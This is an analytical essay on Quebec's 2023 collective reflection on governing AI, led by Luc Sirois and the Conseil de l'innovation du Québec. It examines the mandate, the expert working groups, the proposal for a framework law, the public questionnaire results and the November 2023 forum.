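# Luc Sirois and Quebec's 2023 collective reflection on governing AI

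## The April 2023 mandate and how Luc Sirois presented it

In April 2023 the government of Quebec asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council), a body it had set up to promote innovation, to lead a discussion of how the province should govern artificial intelligence. Luc Sirois, the Council's executive director and Quebec's chief innovator, directed the exercise, which was officially called the *réflexion collective* (collective reflection) and ran until January 2024. According to the Council's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024), nearly 250 experts took part in more than 25 meetings and workshops across six themes. The Council also invited contributions from the public and held a one-day forum in Montreal.

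The reflection's recommendations went to the province's economy ministry in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024) ("Ready for AI"). One was to create a public register of the AI systems used in public administration. Within weeks, on 29 February 2024, the digital minister, Éric Caire, announced a new obligation for public bodies, which the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) presented as a response to that recommendation.

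### The Council and its chief innovator

Pierre Fitzgibbon, the economy minister, announced the Council and Sirois's appointment on 10 December 2020. The mandate, set out in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises* (2020), was to energise innovation in companies and in Quebec society. The Council would try to raise the economic and social returns of the province's innovation networks, spread good practice among companies and researchers, and measure Quebec's performance against other places, but its mandate did not include regulation. Lupien, in *Luc Sirois at the Ghislain Dufour Business Forum*, describes the Council as a non-profit organisation, though one that takes its mandate from the economy minister.

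Sirois was the first chief innovator. He is an engineer and entrepreneur, not an AI researcher or a lawyer. According to *Leading the charge for innovation in Quebec* (Dougherty, 2023), a profile for McGill University's alumni magazine, he studied electrical engineering at McGill, rose quickly at the telephone company Bell, earned an MBA at Harvard and joined the consultancy McKinsey. He then co-founded Resonant Medical, which built 3D ultrasound equipment for aiming radiotherapy at tumours. In a talk to a management seminar in Paris, written up in *La révolution de l'innovation pour l'avenir des nations* (Unger and Sirois, 2024), Sirois said that the hospital where the technology began did not welcome the company and that his team had to get in almost in secret.

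He drew on that experience when he co-founded Hacking Health in 2012. Its weekend events brought together 200 to 300 people from different fields, including clinicians, engineers and designers, who produced working projects by Sunday evening. Sirois later ran Prompt, an organisation that pairs Quebec companies with university researchers, before joining the Council.

The government gave no reason in April 2023 for choosing the Council, but this record suggests some. Sirois had spent a decade getting people from different professions to work on a common problem. He had also run a consultation for the same ministry. The 2020 announcement gave him and the Council the job of helping to consult on a new research and innovation strategy, and Dougherty credits his team with developing the resulting strategy. The Council also already included an AI-sector organisation, Forum IA Québec, which had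 joined it on 31 January 2023. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) said this merger would "accelerate" the development of AI across the province.

### From a question in the Assembly to a mandate

ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to an estimate cited in *« ChatGPT, qu'es-tu? »* (Houle, 2023), a research note for the library of Quebec's National Assembly. On 29 March 2023 Mila (2023), the Montreal AI institute, announced that its founder, Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The federal Parliament was considering a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that people in business and research had urged Parliament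 to proceed with the legislation, and on 24 April the bill went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

On 6 April, Frédéric Beauchemin, innovation spokesman for the opposition Liberals, used ChatGPT to draft a question that he put to Fitzgibbon in Quebec's legislature. Fitzgibbon answered that he would meet AI experts the following Wednesday to think about an ethical framework, according to CTV News' *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* (2023). He had also invited the opposition parties. The meeting, which Mila hosted on 12 April, was therefore the minister's initiative, and he had already planned it when the Liberals raised the matter.

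The main account of what people said there is a statement that one of the guests released the same day. In *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation*, Beauchemin (2023) thanked the minister for the invitation and then criticized the government. He wrote that the discussions with the researchers confirmed that Quebec had to have a national public discussion on the future of AI, and that the governing party, the Coalition Avenir Québec, had to let Quebecers "see, hear and understand" what the technology involved. The statement is a politician's summary and doesn't quote the researchers, but it shows that the opposition as well as the minister demanded a public debate.

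Fitzgibbon made the mandate official on 27 April. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023) traced it directly to the meeting at Mila. It promised that groups of experts with a wide range of perspectives would work towards a framework for ethical and responsible AI, and that people from the AI field and civil society could state their views at public forums. The government would publish the groups' work and the forum participants' contributions. Recommendations "could" follow in autumn 2023.

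A week later, on 4 May, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) launched the exercise with a firmer timetable. It planned to consult experts first, then hear from civil society at public forums, and then write and publish a report by the end of autumn. Two people were to lead each theme, though the Council ended up with fifteen co-leads for the six themes.

The Council kept the promises on expert groups and on publishing its material. In early June it was still announcing several forums, but it held only one, on 2 November, and wrote in the participants' booklet that the event was not a public consultation. The report came out in January, some weeks late. No one had promised legislation. In April, Fitzgibbon said only that the government would determine the next steps once the consultation was over.

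The Council's launch announcement listed six themes:

1. the governance framework for AI;
2. the framework for investment in research and in the private sector;
3. the framework for the state's own use of AI;
4. the effects of AI on work and employment;
5. the other effects of AI on society;
6. Quebec's role in the international governance of AI.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec records that the Council and the economy ministry chose these themes together. They did so before the Council had finished recruiting the co-leads. The themes cover more than rules. The second concerns how public money should support AI research and companies, and the group on the sixth was to look for ways to strengthen Quebec's reputation as a world leader in responsible AI. "Other effects on society" came to mean democracy, the environment, and arts and culture. No theme covered the danger that Bengio and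 the other signatories of the March letter had just warned about, the race to build ever more powerful systems.

The wording of the mandate also changed. In April and early May, its stated purpose was to define the *enjeux*, or issues, that AI raises. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), a discussion booklet dated 4 June, expanded this to "les enjeux et les opportunités", the issues and the opportunities. By January 2024, the Council also described its task as creating the conditions for Quebec to prosper in the age of AI. These changes were not sinister, and it would have been odd to discuss AI policy without considering AI's benefits. But the finished exercise was broader than the one the minister had announced, and the additions brought it closer to the Council's ordinary work.

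### "Responsible and ambitious"

The April announcement quoted Fitzgibbon, Caire and Sirois, who each used the word "responsible", but about different things. Fitzgibbon applied it to governing AI. He said the development and use of AI called for thinking about guardrails (*balises*) because the technology was reaching every sector of society. Caire was talking about the responsible use of AI inside government. He called social acceptability a key factor there and argued that, with proper governance, AI could become an essential tool for the state's digital transformation.

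Sirois said the collective reflection would give Quebec a vision "à la fois responsable et ambitieuse" (both responsible and ambitious), with AI serving economic, cultural, social and environmental development. He did not mention rules, limits or risks. Of the three, the economy minister came closest to talking about regulation.

The ambitious half of that pairing predated the mandate. When Forum IA Québec joined the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec in January 2023, the Council said that the merger would help to carry out "une vision ambitieuse pour le secteur". The launch announcement of 4 May ends with the same sentence, except that the vision is now "à la fois ambitieuse et responsable". The open letter, the meeting at Mila and the mandate all came between the two texts. A line of standard text is weak evidence, but the change suggests that the Council added responsibility to an ambition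 it already had, rather than starting over by asking what to restrain.

The June booklet, which the Council produced under Sirois's direction, discusses harm more than Sirois did in April. It opens with Quebec's strengths (seventh in the world in AI by one British ranking, more than 580 small and medium-sized companies) and then covers the risks. Text generators produce false information and could feed disinformation campaigns. A Dutch court had found a government anti-fraud system illegal. Predictive systems had discriminated against good pupils at schools with weak reputations, against low-income job applicants and against racialised people in the justice system. Training models uses a great deal of energy. The Council also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that automation could affect two thirds of existing jobs, and warns that even responsible use would bring serious disruption.

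These are all harms from existing or near-term systems. The introduction does not mention people losing control of advanced AI, although Bengio, the province's best-known AI scientist, had raised that concern publicly two months earlier.

Sirois came closest to raising the loss of human control over AI in the August McGill profile. Dougherty first paraphrases Bengio as wanting better guardrails to prevent a possible loss of control, then writes that Sirois "shares some of Bengio's concerns", without specifying which. Sirois's own words are much milder. He sees plenty of good in AI and adds, "let's make sure to have responsible mechanisms", which could equally refer to a concern about biased hiring software.

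By the November forum, Sirois was using stronger language about both the promise of AI and its challenges. In his preface to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de participation* (2023), the booklet for attendees, he wrote that AI and its large-scale adoption would "literally" upend every sphere of human activity, and that it held great promise but also "d'énormes défis" (enormous challenges). He did not name any of these challenges, and he treated the adoption itself as settled.

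Sirois spent most of the preface thanking people. He named all fifteen co-leads, wrote that it had seemed quite natural to share the direction of the work with leaders from different parts of society, and told everyone who had taken part that they were enriching the "intelligence collective" on the future of AI in Quebec and doing the nation an important service. The founder of Hacking Health might be expected to talk this way, but he was also presenting the recommendations as belonging to more people than the Council. His own talk that morning was titled "Un modèle québécois unique au monde" (a Quebec model unique in the world). He spoke about Quebec's leadership and left the dangers of AI to Bengio, who spoke in the same opening session on governing risks and making AI safe.

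Trust appears more in the Council's documents than in Sirois's statements. In its final account of the exercise, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec wrote that the future governance framework should strengthen citizens' trust in AI, increase its benefits and reduce its harms. Caire's remark about social acceptability rests on the same reasoning, that rules are partly a way to get AI adopted because people will not accept a technology they distrust. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it doesn't help much with uses of AI that people trust but that harm them anyway, or with uses that shouldn't go ahead at all.

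### A promoter of innovation as adviser on limits

The Council's position seemed awkward, because a body whose mission is to increase innovation had to advise on how far to constrain AI. Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte, who had main responsibility for the exercise and co-wrote the final report, was the Council's director for the adoption of innovation and AI. The strategy that Sirois's team had helped develop set aside 217.2 million Canadian dollars for AI measures, which the Gouvernement du Québec listed among the highlights when it announced the mandate. Fitzgibbon was also involved in both promoting AI and considering how to constrain it. *Legal framework for artificial intelligence*, an overview by the law firm Langlois, notes that in June 2023, while the Council's groups were at work, he announced Confiance IA, a public-private industrial research consortium for ethical and reliable AI.

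The Council responded by bringing in co-leads from outside, among them the president of a trade union federation and the chair of the province's commission on ethics in science and technology, and by publishing its papers so that others could check them. This partly answers the concern, because a union president who disagreed with the final report could say so in public, and the Council knew it. Outsiders had a real part in the discussion but much less say over its scope. The Council had picked the co-leads, chosen the members of the working groups jointly with them, and settled the themes with the ministry, and its staff wrote the report.

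The opposition parties objected on other grounds. The Liberals had asked for a parliamentary commission on ChatGPT, and on 7 June the National Assembly's Committee on Labour and the Economy met to decide whether to open its own inquiry. The Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Statuer sur la possibilité que la Commission se saisisse d'un mandat d'initiative* (2023) lists the proposed subject as GPT technology and the upheaval it would cause in Quebec's labour market. The government side refused. In CTV News' *There will be no parliamentary commission on ChatGPT in Quebec* (2023), the Liberals accuse the government of a lack of transparency, and Haroun Bouazzi of the left-wing party Québec solidaire calls the decision irresponsible, citing job losses and risks to democracy.

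Fitzgibbon replied that the government was already consulting experts, including Bengio, and would make the results public. In that report, both parties wanted to hear the experts themselves, but neither objected to an innovation council doing the consulting. The minister's reply made the Council's consultation more important, because it was now the government's reason for not holding a parliamentary one. Members of rival parties could have questioned witnesses in public at a parliamentary inquiry, whereas the Council's workshops were by invitation.

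On 8 June, the day after the refusal, the Council opened its online questionnaire. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle* invited answers from anyone with expertise or a point of view on the effects of AI, whether from their work, research or family life. The questionnaire let the public give its views, but it did not provide the chance to hear and question experts, which the opposition had requested.

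## The expert working groups, May to November 2023

The longer discussions of what Quebec should do took place in six invitation-only working groups, one for each theme. Anyone could answer the questionnaire that opened on 8 June. By then the Council had been meeting for almost a month with its fifteen co-leads, who included a union president, a law professor, the province's chief scientist and the heads of several AI organisations.

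### From the first meeting to the recommendations

The Council brought all the co-leads together on 12 May 2023. It then met those of each theme separately, first to settle the scope (between 23 May and 5 June) and later to go into more depth. According to the final activity report of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the aim was to agree on what the government had asked for, what each co-lead would contribute and which issues each group should take up. The co-leads, with the number of people the Council lists as consulted on each theme and the number of workshops, were:

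| Theme | Co-leads | People consulted | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance framework | Anne-Sophie Hulin (Université de Sherbrooke); Sophie Larivière-Mantha (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the engineers' professional order) | 25 | 2 |
| 2. Investment in research and the private sector | Rémi Quirion (Fonds de recherche du Québec, the public research funder); Julien Billot (Scale AI); Luc Vinet (IVADO) | 43 | 4 |
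| 3. The state's use of AI | Kathy Malas (CISSS de la Montérégie-Ouest, a regional health authority); Monique Brodeur (Conseil supérieur de l'éducation); Robert Luong (Hydro-Québec, the electricity utility) | 30 | 2 |
| 4. Work and employment | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin (CIRANO, a research centre on organisations); Éric Gingras (Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation) | 29 | 2 |
| 5. Other effects on society | Lyse Langlois (OBVIA, an observatory on the social effects of AI); Jocelyn Maclure (the province's commission on ethics in science and technology); Sophie Fallaha (CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise in AI) | 35 | 3 |
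| 6. International governance | Valérie Pisano (Mila); Catherine Régis (Global Partnership on AI) | 11 | 1 |

Nine people appear under more than one theme.

The discussion booklet, dated 4 June, set out the method and the scope of each theme. The scoping meeting for theme 5 took place the next day, and the first workshops followed on 9 June. Since there is no single definition of responsible AI development, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec offered the groups two. The first, from Marc-Antoine Dilhac of the Université de Montréal, required compatibility with people's moral interests and fundamental rights. The second, from Mila and UN-Habitat, covered all the choices that go into a system over its life cycle, whatever its purpose.

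Meanwhile, the Council prepared background studies, called state-of-play papers, to give the groups a common set of facts. The papers drew on research literature, interviews and documents from bodies such as the Quebec bar. The Council also met more than twelve ministries, seven of which supplied lists of their AI reports and projects. It published five papers, but none for themes 4 and 6. One paper covered the law that already applied to AI, two covered public investment (in research and in companies), one covered AI in public administration, and one covered democracy, the environment and the arts.

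Fourteen workshops took place between 9 June and 2 October. The plan in the booklet was for two rounds. In the first, experts would name the main issues and suggest early recommendations. In the second, working from the state-of-play paper, they would correct its facts, look for disagreements and consider whom the recommendations would affect. Themes 1 to 4 had both rounds. Theme 5 had one workshop each on democracy, the arts and the environment, on three consecutive days in August, and theme 6 had a single workshop on 12 June. The experts on these two themes therefore had no second workshop in which to test the conclusions, though focus groups and individual interviews filled some of the gaps, including two focus groups for theme 6 in July.

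For the last step, a smaller group made up of the Council and the co-leads held four sessions on the recommendations, which the activity report dates to 29 and 30 September, 18 October and 27 November. The booklet had said that each group would define the actions it favoured, but the Council and the co-leads settled the recommendations. If the report's dates are right, they started before the last two workshops, which were held on 2 October.

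Aviseo, a strategy consultancy, worked on the exercise throughout. The Council credits six Aviseo staff members with strategic advice, and the firm helped write the workshop notes. The notes hardly ever attribute a view to a named person. They refer to "the respondents", "some participants" or "one participant", so readers can see that people disagreed, but usually not who or how many.

### Who the "nearly 250" were

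The Council and the co-leads looked for members with technical or social expertise in the development and use of AI, and for a mix of disciplines, professions and workplaces.

The annex to the Council's activity report lists 224 names: 15 co-leads, 163 people consulted and 46 government officials. The headline figure must therefore include the co-leads and officials, and even then the list falls short of it. However, the annex omits at least seven people named in the thematic dossiers (the collections of notes, reports and slides that the Council published for each theme), including the McGill computer scientist David Rolnick.

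The headline numbers also changed oddly. In October, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités préliminaire* (2023) reported "more than 200" experts and more than 35 meetings. By January, the Council reported nearly 250 experts and more than 25 meetings, although it had added only five names to the list and one session to the calendar. It probably changed what it counted as a meeting. The consultation was not small, but 163 is a better figure for the outside experts than 250.

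About two in five of those 163 are listed under a university, college or business school. Industry members came from companies including Bombardier, Thales, CAE and Ubisoft, and from small AI firms. Two of the academics also worked for Google. Three unions and two employers' groups (the Conseil du patronat and the federation of chambers of commerce) joined the group on work, and one of the unions also joined theme 3. The umbrella body for Quebec's professional orders and the head of the optometrists' order also took part. Diane Poitras, president of the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, joined theme 1. The small group on international governance included people from AI Sweden and the British High Commission.

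Of the 46 officials, 39 were from Quebec and seven from Ottawa. Five worked for the economy ministry, which had given the Council its mandate and would receive the report. Six of the federal officials came from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Council also met with that department three times that summer.

Bengio is not on the list, although Fitzgibbon had named him in June among the experts the government was consulting. Few people on the list joined because AI might affect them rather than because they had studied it. The clearest cases, both in the group on the state's use of AI, are two patient partners, who advise the health system from their own experience of care.

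### How the theme 1 group came to propose a law

The process was fullest for Theme 1, on the governance framework. Hulin and Larivière-Mantha met the Council on 23 May to set the scope, and again on 30 May. On 9 June they asked their experts what the main problems of governing AI were, which lines of thought should come first, and which values should guide the framework.

*Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's dossier for the theme, contains the notes from that day. Participants agreed on six problems, including poor public understanding of AI and uncertainty about who should answer for the harm it causes. They agreed that privacy law and other rules already applied to AI. They also wanted to build on the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of ten principles for responsible AI.

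Participants had not yet agreed on a law. The June notes record questions about whether the state should be permissive or protective, and whether rules should apply sector by sector or across the economy. Some participants raised the idea of companies regulating themselves, but others were very sceptical. One suggestion, which pointed towards what came later, was that Quebec could borrow from the European Union's draft AI law. Participants described the draft as setting priorities at a general level and leaving the details to bodies that could react faster.

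Focus groups followed on 30 June, 4 July and 19 July, though the co-leads count four, in July and August. Experts who could not attend sent written contributions. On 2 October the group discussed a draft report, and Hulin and Larivière-Mantha finished it at the end of the month.

The group argued for a law largely by ruling out the alternatives. Letting the courts adapt existing law case by case would be slow and uneven, and would leave political choices to judges. Technical standards apply easily across borders and are familiar to companies, but they are generally voluntary, industry dominates the writing of them, and the bodies that issue them are not under democratic control. Most members also thought that Quebec couldn't rely on self-regulation alone. The group concluded that only a law would be both binding and democratic.

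The group then had to explain why Quebec needed its own law when Ottawa already had a bill, C-27. It answered that neither level of government has exclusive jurisdiction over AI, just as neither has it over the environment. The federal bill was based on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade, so it probably would not cover a system developed, sold and used within Quebec. It also left out public bodies altogether. A provincial law could cover both. This is the best argument in the report because it rests on specific systems that the planned rules would otherwise miss. Some people still feared duplication, and the co-leads accepted that the two laws would have to fit together.

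The proposed framework law would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for greater risks. It would ban uses such as mass surveillance and social scoring, set conditions for systems with significant risks, and impose few requirements on tools such as restaurant booking systems. It would apply to public bodies, companies and individuals, and give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress.

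The group made one exception to regulating by use. Generative and other very capable systems have no single use, so nobody can classify them by use, and their errors carry over into every application built on them. The co-leads suggested that Quebec might have to regulate these systems themselves to avoid a loss of control, and cited a blog post by Bengio. The Council had not made loss of control a theme, but the experts brought it into the record from their reading.

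The experts also agreed that Quebec needed an independent body to enforce the law, but not on how it should be structured. Some worried about the cost, others about bureaucracy or overlap with federal institutions. The co-leads reported these reservations but kept the recommendation, saying that further work should settle the body's structure.

The co-leads criticised C-27 for leaving central questions, such as which systems count as "high-impact", to regulations that the government could write later or never. Yet they wanted their own framework law to leave many of the rules to regulation too, so that it could keep up with the technology. The difference was in who would write those regulations, since several experts strongly preferred the independent body to the government. The group also wanted consultation on every draft regulation and periodic review by the legislature. Without an independent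 body, the Quebec proposal would share much of the weakness the co-leads criticised in the federal bill.

Hulin and Larivière-Mantha wrote the report as a synthesis, and it records no votes. They acknowledged its limits, blaming the tight summer schedule for some of the gaps, and warned the government not to let urgency lead to improvised half-measures. They proposed a temporary steering committee to help draft the law and advise on urgent matters in the meantime. They also refused to use the term "responsible AI", then popular with ministers and the Council, because they believed that only people can be responsible. They preferred to write of the responsible development or use of AI.

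### The state, society and public investment

The group on the state's own use of AI was more enthusiastic about the technology. According to the notes in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'état*, participants hoped that AI would help to reach isolated people, personalise services and free public servants from routine tasks. They also found that the state had no framework for determining who would be accountable for harm from an AI system, and wanted citizens to be able to reach a human when an automated answer was unsatisfactory. They could not agree on whether private companies should have to share data with the state.

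This group also discussed work. Participants feared that public employees would come to depend on AI and gradually lose the ability to think and act without it. One of their examples was a machine that screens for diabetic eye disease. They said health professionals should know what to do when such a system breaks down.

Theme 5 produced a longer and more critical set of proposals. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les autres impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, the theme's co-leads began with the lack of evidence, since much of the research on AI and democracy, culture or the environment came from other countries and might not hold in Quebec. They asked the government to fund local studies and to make digital platforms open their data to designated researchers, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does. According to its notes, the environment workshop went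 beyond asking for cleaner AI, warning against a "techno-solutionist" trap and calling for some uses to be given up altogether.

Themes 1 and 5 have reports signed by their co-leads. The dossiers for themes 2 and 3 contain only the workshop notes, the forum slides and one extra recommendation on intellectual property, so it is harder to tell what those co-leads thought or which of the participants' many suggestions they found convincing.

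Affiliations matter most for theme 2, which asked how the government should invest public money in AI research and companies, because the people in charge had an interest in the answer. Quirion headed the Fonds de recherche du Québec, which gives out public research grants. Billot ran Scale AI and Vinet ran IVADO. Participants described both organizations as ways the public sector already worked with private AI researchers. Four of the 43 people consulted also worked for the Fonds, and one for IVADO.

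The group asked for larger budgets, but according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, participants in the research workshops thought longer programmes, ideally of three to seven years, mattered more than additional money. They wanted the state to measure what its AI research spending achieved, including social benefits. They also pointed out that nobody had defined "responsible" AI precisely enough to guide investment, despite the two definitions in the booklet.

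Participants in the private-sector workshops disagreed on whether to concentrate funds on strategic industries such as health and aerospace or to support AI across the economy. Some of the researchers doubted that Quebec's habit of publishing its AI code openly was the best way to profit from public investment. Seven people, six of them working in law or intellectual property, helped draft the extra recommendation, which called for a provincial strategy to protect and commercialise AI technology.

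Several suggestions would have given the organisers more work. Participants proposed that IVADO rent computing power to small companies, that IVADO or the Council run places where researchers and practitioners could meet, and that a new body or an existing one such as the Council coordinate the AI sector. A group with more distance from these organisations would have been a better judge of whether they should get the work, though the ideas may be good and the participants may have reached them without prompting.

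The balance between themes raises a similar problem. Although the exercise was about how to govern AI, it included four workshops on investment and two on the governance framework. The difference arose because the Council had divided theme 2, investment, into research and private-sector halves, with two workshops for each.

The Council never presented the working groups as open to everyone. It said it was asking the public to contribute in writing because it could consult only a limited number of experts in the workshops.

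## The public call for contributions and the public forum, June to November 2023

The Council let people outside the working groups take part through an online questionnaire, open from 8 June to 14 July 2023, and a one-day forum on 2 November.

### Who answered the questionnaire

The Council promoted the questionnaire through a press release, an open letter from Sirois in the newspaper *La Presse*, social media and paid advertising. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023), the call appeared on screens about 586,000 times and the campaign brought 6,300 visits to the web page. People submitted 601 questionnaires, and the Council kept 422 of them. It gives this share as 70.8%, but 422 out of 601 is 70.2%.

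A valid response needed a first and last name, answers to the demographic questions and an answer to at least one question about AI. When someone replied twice, the Council kept the later version. It discarded some responses because the respondents gave false names, but it never verified identities, so it can only have caught the obvious cases.

About 89% of the remaining respondents had a university degree, compared with 34% of Quebec's population, and 82% worked full time, compared with 53%. By their own description, 29% were AI specialists and another 53% were specialists in some other field. Every region except the Côte-Nord had at least one respondent, though Montreal was overrepresented. The Council also noticed a surge of replies from the arts when SODEC, Quebec's funding agency for cultural businesses, shared the call.

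About 77% of respondents answered for themselves and 23% for an organisation. The organisations included nine professional orders (from dentists to translators), a union confederation, IBM Canada and the comedy company Juste pour rire. Revenu Québec (the tax agency) and the Ministère du Conseil exécutif (the premier's department) also replied, although the government itself had ordered the consultation. At least ten of the listed organisations also had people in the working groups or among the officials consulted. The questionnaire still reached many people the workshops had missed, particularly artists, teachers and small companies.

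The Council told anyone replying for an organisation to answer every question on that organisation's behalf. It counted each reply once, so the nurses' professional order had the same weight in the percentages as an individual illustrator.

For these reasons, the results do not measure what Quebecers thought about AI. The Council acknowledges in its conclusion that the sample was not representative and that the analysis "n'est pas le reflet de l'opinion publique" (does not reflect public opinion). The Council had wanted ideas and arguments from well-informed people more than a poll. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because people chose whether to take part and those with a stake in AI had more reason to.

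### What the respondents wanted

Of the respondents, 68% expected AI to affect their own lives positively over the next five years, and 21% expected it to affect them negatively. The Council remarked that one might have expected a different result given the public debate at the time. The number of AI specialists who responded probably explains some of the optimism, but replies from worried artists lowered the positive share, so it's hard to say whether that share would have been higher or lower for Quebec as a whole.

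Between 78% and 82% of respondents were comfortable with massive use of AI in areas such as transport, energy and natural resources, compared with 36% to 56% for education, the media, arts and culture, immigration and justice. Their reluctance about the second group of sectors is more informative than their general optimism, because one would expect a group with so many AI specialists to be relaxed about the technology.

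Each person could choose up to three risks from a list. The Council reports 20% for manipulation of public opinion, 19% for the security of people, institutions and nations, 7% for employment and 4% for the environment. These figures could be shares of respondents or shares of all the choices made. If they are shares of choices, the proportion of people who named manipulation is much higher than 20%, because most people probably chose more than one risk. For example, if everyone chose three, 20% of the choices would represent 60% of the people.

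The percentages are almost certainly shares of all responses, although the Council once writes of a "proportion of respondents". For the matching question on benefits, it says the top four answers made up 66% of "total responses". The arithmetic also supports this reading, because if everyone had picked three risks and none had attracted more than 20% of respondents, the list would have needed at least fifteen options. The share of respondents who chose manipulation was therefore between 20% and 60%, probably towards the upper end, and the share who chose employment was between 7% and 21%.

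When asked how to regulate AI, 34.8% chose legal liability, the most popular option. Another 14.5% chose controls and audits, and 14.2% chose standards and certification. The remaining 36.5% covers regulation by level of risk and any other answers, so the risk-based approach that the theme 1 experts favoured may have been a close second.

The supporters of legal liability also disagreed about who should be liable. Some distrusted the state and feared that regulation would slow innovation or drive jobs abroad. They wanted individuals held liable for how they used AI, for instance when someone used an image generator to commit fraud. Others distrusted the industry and wanted developers held liable for the harm their systems caused, including harm from bad advice. A government could not satisfy both groups simply by choosing liability, and the 34.8% does not show how large each group was.

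A separate question listed four ways to reduce risk. A majority of respondents (52.4%) wanted the government to identify potentially risky uses of AI and regulate them according to severity, without banning them outright. The other options were to ban risky uses before release, to regulate only proven risks, or to protect people's rights without trying to identify risky uses. Within the majority, a few respondents said regulation could extend to banning some systems, and others wanted compulsory risk assessments that could delay a product's sale. The Council concluded that it was hard to find a consensus beyond statements of principle.

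Between 80% and 85% of respondents considered almost every government action on the Council's list urgent or very urgent. The exception was promoting studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 55%. The Council inferred that expectations of the government were high, but this applies only to the respondents, because people who volunteer to answer a questionnaire about regulating AI are more likely than others to think the matter urgent. Many respondents were both optimistic about AI and in favour of government action. Since 68% expected to benefit and at least 80% called a given measure urgent, at least 48% held both views.

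### Extinction, a moratorium and other written answers

Respondents also wrote nearly 100,000 words of comments. Some of those who wanted to ban risky uses feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and compared the threat to nuclear weapons. Others feared that people would lose control of a system with destructive capabilities. In a minority of the comments on governance, respondents argued either that the state should not regulate AI at all or that it should impose a general moratorium and then authorise development gradually. Under theme 5, some asked for more work on safety mechanisms instead of simply making systems more powerful.

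The Council does not say how many respondents were in each of these groups, so readers cannot tell from its analysis how many feared extinction. Those who did had to raise the danger under other headings, as the theme 1 co-leads had to.

The comments were the most useful part of the exercise, because their arguments can be judged on their merits without a representative sample. One respondent who worked in AI said that commercial pressure led to excessive risks and that responsible release counted for little in decisions. This person thought compulsory certification could help employees who wanted to do things properly but were outnumbered. Another respondent wanted companies to keep logs of their systems' answers so that investigators could trace responsibility. Others proposed barring suppliers of AI to the state from hiding behind confidentiality agreements, and giving workers the right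 to refuse to train a system that might replace them.

Many artists wanted full control over their work, or at least fair payment when developers had used it to train AI without their consent. The comments on liability, certification, risk and employment all raise this concern. The surge from SODEC makes it impossible to say how widely other Quebecers shared this concern, but it gave the Council a detailed account of the problem from the people affected.

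Respondents with different preferences also doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. Some supporters of audits wondered whether it could acquire and keep the necessary expertise. Some supporters of regulation by severity doubted that it could adapt quickly enough or provide enough resources, and those who preferred to rely on individual rights had little confidence that it could set the right level of risk. Any proposal for a new law would have to address this objection, regardless of who the respondents were.

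The Council extracted the main ideas from the comments, grouped them and rewrote them as paragraphs. Like the workshop notes, the summary mostly refers to "some" or "several" respondents. The Council also published the original contributions of those who agreed, so readers can at least check the summary against them.

The analysis came late for the working groups. The Council wrote that it would inform the rest of the exercise, including workshops with experts, but the Council dated the analysis October 2023, and the last two workshops took place on 2 October. Unless the Council shared results earlier, the experts finished their workshops without them. The co-leads could still use the analysis in their later sessions on the recommendations.

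### The forum of 2 November

The forum took place at the Centre Mont-Royal in Montreal and online. In the introduction to its final activity report, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec says that more than 1,500 people came together and exchanged views. Later in the report, it gives a fuller account, in which nearly 1,500 people registered and about 250 of them attended in person. The fuller account is safer to rely on, because people who register for an online event often don't watch it, and the Council does not say how many did.

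Before any of the experts spoke, the host, Christian Bouchard, opened the day by reading a fable that ChatGPT had written in the style of La Fontaine. The prompt specified a fox who favoured leaving technology alone and an owl who preferred caution. In the fable, the owl asks what will happen when AI surpasses humans, and the moral is to move forward with prudence.

The timetable in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's booklet for participants allotted the day as follows:

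| Session | Speakers | Talks (minutes) | Public questions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and opportunities | Pierre Fitzgibbon; Frantz Saintellemy (LeddarTech); Yoshua Bengio; Ollivier Dyens (McGill); Luc Sirois | 60 | 0 |
| Work | Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin; Éric Gingras | 20 | 25 |
| Society, democracy, the arts and the environment | Lyse Langlois; François Boucher (the ethics commission); Marie-Julie Desrochers (a coalition for cultural diversity); Sasha Luccioni (Hugging Face, an AI company) | 50 | 35 |
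| The state as a pioneer of responsible AI | Éric Caire | 15 | 0 |
| Governance framework | Anne-Sophie Hulin; Sophie Larivière-Mantha | 20 | 25 |
| AI in the main functions of the state | Monique Brodeur; Kathy Malas | 25 | 20 |
| Research and safer systems | Luc Vinet; Carole Jabet (Fonds de recherche du Québec); Julien Billot | 40 | 35 |

Fitzgibbon then closed the day with a speech on AI as a lever for innovation.

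Bengio spoke by video on governing the risks of AI, in an hour he shared with four other speakers. He was one of the experts the opposition had asked for in June, but the programme included no time for the audience to question him or either of the two ministers.

Apart from Bengio and the ministers, everyone on the programme had already worked on the exercise. Nine of the nineteen speakers were co-leads. The others had taken part in the working groups, helped with research or, like Sirois and Saintellemy, belonged to the Council's project team. This made sense for an event meant to present the groups' work, but no outside critic was on the programme to respond to it.

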